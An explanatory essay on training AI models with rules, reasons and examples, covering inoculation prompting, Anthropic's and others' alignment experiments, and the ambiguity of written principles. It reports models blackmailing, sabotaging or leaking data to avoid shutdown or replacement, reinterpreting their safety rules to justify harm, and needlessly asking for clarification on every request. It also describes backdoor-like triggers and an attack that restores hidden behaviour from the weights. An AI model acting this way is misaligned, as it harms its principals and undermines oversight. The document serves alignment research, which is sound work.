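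The likely explanation is that training changes a model most where it gives the examples low probability. Suppose the model would answer an English question in Spanish 1 percent of the time. The choice of Spanish then adds −log 0.01, or 4.6, to the training loss, and training lowers the loss by making the model more likely to use Spanish in general. If the prompt says to use Spanish, the model might already do so 95 percent of the time. The loss is then 0.05, which leaves little to learn about Spanish, while the capitals are still as improbable as before. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away".

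Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every prompt. The model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. An instruction that described the model as a writer of code, without mentioning any flaws, didn't help. Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the instructions that bring out the behaviour most strongly before training tend to suppress it best afterwards. Developers can therefore compare instructions by testing them on the model before training it.

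Small changes in wording can matter more than they would if the model were simply taking in the explanation. Tan and colleagues found that "malicious" worked better than "evil". Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that had led GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning, to claim to be Adolf Hitler in 31 percent of answers about its name. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and removing it afterwards mostly stopped this. But when the researchers put the instruction back, nearly all the answers made the claim, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought it back. The instruction had partly become a trigger, so similar wording could set off the behaviour even when it meant the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise reports that a negated instruction can still trigger bad behaviour.

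Anthropic still used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English instruction with a new token that stands for the unwanted behaviour, then deleting the token before release so that no user can type it. In a test with a Qwen model and bad advice about extreme sports, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32 percent of the time after an earlier version of inoculation and 0.1 percent of the time after theirs. The new method failed for flattery and harassment. It also hides the behaviour without removing it, and attackers with access to the weights could bring part of it back in two other models.

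### Right actions with good reasons

In these experiments, the developer used words to explain away something unwanted, but words can also explain why a good action is good. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4. Earlier research had found that models sometimes did serious harm in staged dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three such tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime).

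The researchers first generated dilemmas much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned it on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. Next, they produced transcripts after instructing the model to think carefully, oppose deception and leave important decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts with the right action. The model now tended to discuss its ethical obligations instead of just passing over the chance to do wrong. Training on the best set of these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent.

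Every example in both sets showed correct behaviour. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone may object to blackmail, or may just be working on another task. An explanation of why blackmail would be wrong makes the second reading less likely. The amount of data doesn't account for the difference, because the results were similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts. But the added instruction also introduced particular values, such as deference to humans, and may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons.

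Another dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant answers thoughtfully, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Misbehaviour was about 1 percent after training on either three million tokens of this advice or about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The advice also gave better results on a broader set of safety tests, which suggests that the model had learned more than how to recognise a staged dilemma.

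To write the advice, Claude drafted a user's question and revised it, then drafted an answer and rewrote that with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution at hand. The researchers left out one step at a time:

| How they made the advice dataset | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|
| All steps | about 1% |
| Without revising the questions | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answers | 19% |

A model instructed to follow the constitution wrote the first drafts of the answers, but training on those drafts barely improved on the original 22 percent, even though they contained some reasoning. Most of the benefit came from checking each answer against a written document, so the rules helped here mainly by improving the examples.

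### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues ran similar tests on two open models with 32 billion weights. In these tests, the model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by causing harm, such as leaking company data. The researchers wrote a spec that explained, among other things, why fear of replacement can distort a model's judgement. The table shows how often the models did harm.

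| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the following | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. The demonstrations were short conversations, so the models had to apply what they learned to a very different kind of task. However, the spec directly covered self-preservation, which the tests measure, so a spec that covered it less might not have helped as much.

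The advantage can disappear when there are many demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept the documents the same and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With few demonstrations, the documents made a large difference, and training on demonstrations alone took 10 to 60 times as much data to do as well. At the upper end of the range, Qwen3-32B did almost no harm with or without the documents, as long as the demonstrations included reasoning. Because both scores were close to zero, the test couldn't show whether the documents still helped in harder cases.

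Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated the rules with no explanation, another added the reasons for each rule, and a third added many subrules and was as long as the one with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. They differed more on what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

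| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule against sharing customer data "without authorisation" leaves room to argue about what counts as authorisation. A subrule closes one such gap, while the reason for the rule, that customers gave the firm their data for a limited purpose, counts against many arguments for sharing the data, including some that nobody foresaw.

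A later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found no such benefit. It trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that also shared five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from support for America. The three versions differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty, even after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. Each constitution had only one full training run, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The reasons may also have been too weak to help. The third constitution told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which gives little guidance on what counts as harm. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of reason matters, but neither compared good reasons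 with bad ones.

Most of the evidence for giving reasons comes from Anthropic, so tests elsewhere are useful. In June 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported trying to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits, using documents and chat examples. The chat examples helped on all four of the team's safety tests. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the examples, but the team spent weeks getting the documents to work. Its early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team didn't compare documents with and without reasons, so its results support the general approach more than the value of giving reasons.

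The same project also shows how examples that are each reasonable can teach the wrong rule. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team wrote examples of it doing so. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". The examples fitted both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask". An example of a clear request answered directly would have ruled out the second rule. The team now has a language model look for patterns that recur across a whole dataset, because nobody can see this kind of problem in a single example.

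### When the examples contradict the document

If documents act like a prior, examples that contradict them should be able to overturn them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter, which shares out the work by rules about skill and turn-taking, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained copies of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents that described one policy or the other, then fine-tuned every copy on 8,192 assignments in which both policies chose the same crew.

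When the policies later conflicted, the copy with charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the copy with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. This matches the result of the cheese experiment. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2 percent) with ones that favoured the opposite policy, the first copy followed the charter 13 percent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time.

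Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect of the documents is fragile. That is a fair warning to developers, whose training data will contain mistakes. But the other 8,028 assignments carried no information about which policy was right, so the 164 were the only evidence, and all of them favoured profit. An ideal learner would have changed its mind too. Suppose it thinks that any one example has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Each assignment that favours profit then multiplies the odds of profit against the charter by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so five are enough to overturn odds of a million to one.

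More troubling, the change was hard to detect. In ordinary conversation, the copy that now mostly ignored the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as the copy that followed it, so asking the model about its rules would have given a developer no reason to worry.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The models followed those five with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller model. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models made less use of the rules that the examples didn't demonstrate as fine-tuning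 went on. Perhaps fine-tuning on examples that never use a rule teaches models that the rule doesn't apply.

These are simple, artificial tasks, mostly with one training run each, and AI companies may have better methods. Other results are also mixed. Baines and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which the effects of such documents tended to fade when the model later learned to reason, but they also cite Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the effects lasted through later reinforcement learning.

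### What a list of principles leaves open

Even when a model has fully learned a list of rules, the list may not determine how to apply them. Suppose the firm writes three principles for its chatbot's replies: don't promise money the firm doesn't owe, be brief, and sound warm. One reply is short and warm but promises a refund by mistake. Another is long and dry but accurate. The first reply wins two to one if each principle gets one vote, but the second wins if the principles apply in order of importance, starting with the one about money. Three principles that each favour one of two replies can produce eight patterns of votes, and the two methods disagree on two of them.

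*Inverse Constitutional AI*, a method from Arduin Findeis and colleagues, infers principles like these from preference pairs. A language model looks at pairs of responses and suggests principles that would explain people's choices. The method then tests whether a model given only the principles can predict those choices. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used three datasets and six sets of language models to examine how much the result depends on how the principles are applied.

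The researchers compared two ways of applying the same list. In one, a language model read all the principles and picked one of two responses. In the other, the model judged the pair by each principle separately, and the majority of those judgments decided the choice. The two methods agreed 73.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When the researchers rewrote vague principles and dropped those that rarely applied, agreement rose to 78.4 percent.

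| | Original principles | Improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted by a model that read the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices predicted by majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two methods | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The model may have filled gaps in the list with its own preferences, so some of its early lead over the majority vote may not have come from the principles. That lead nearly vanished once the principles were improved. Careful wording therefore helps, but more than one decision in five still depended on who or what applied the list.

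Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73 percent of the time. A model that judged the same pair twice agreed with itself only about 81 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement between models is ordinary inconsistency. Only the remaining gap suggests that they interpret the words differently.

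The specs that companies publish have similar problems. In October 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated many requests that set two reasonable values against each other, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Some of this is to be expected because the companies want different things, so a comparison of OpenAI's models, which share a spec, is more informative. Where those models disagreed most, it was 5 to 13 times as common for all of them to break the spec. The researchers traced many such cases to principles that contradict each other or don't cover the situation. For example, assuming that users mean well can conflict with preventing harm. Disagreement between models could help a developer find the passages that need work, much as disagreement between candidate goals shows which example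 to label next.

### Whether rules explain examples or examples explain rules

The cheeses and the Spanish answers seem to show that rules fix the meaning of examples. There is also an old argument that examples fix the meaning of rules. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. Past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes these numbers follow the same rule as before. A teacher could explain the rule in other words, but the pupil might misunderstand those too. Some explanations have to end in practice, with people simply continuing in the same way.

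In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it isn't clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart thought that general words have a settled core of standard cases and an uncertain edge, where somebody has to decide. In a reply that year, Lon Fuller asked about a working army truck that people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a standard case of a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out, and to decide we have to ask what the rule is for.

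The firm's rule about customers who dispute a charge is also unclear in some cases, such as the polite question about a duplicate charge. If the firm labels that message, it settles how to handle that message and very similar ones. If the firm explains that billing errors can lead to legal complaints, the polite question should go to a human, and so should a message about a billing error that never uses the word "charge". The explanation covers more cases than the label, but only if the system can work out which errors might lead to complaints.

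In an experiment that bears directly on the dispute, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers, with "You are Alice" in every prompt. Afterward, the model still answered in Spanish when told it was Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, it answered in German as Bob too. "You are Alice" could explain the later examples only because earlier examples had given it a meaning.

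The same is probably true of ordinary words. "Always respond in Spanish" could separate Spanish from capitals because the model had already seen a great deal of Spanish in ordinary letters. Examples that distinguish the two were missing from the fine-tuning data, but the model had seen them in the text it learned the language from. If so, a written rule lets a developer draw on examples that others have already supplied. This would explain why rules work well when they use words in their common sense, and why the clauses of an invented charter needed demonstrations. This explanation is inferred from a few experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

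If it is right, the firm can avoid labeling many examples by writing that a human should handle messages from customers who are about to leave. Most people use those words in the same way, and a language model will have been trained on countless messages from such customers. But its training data can't show how this firm weighs a lost customer against an hour of an employee's time, or what the firm's managers mean by a "difficult" account. The firm has to provide examples of those itself, and it will learn most from the cases on which its managers disagree.
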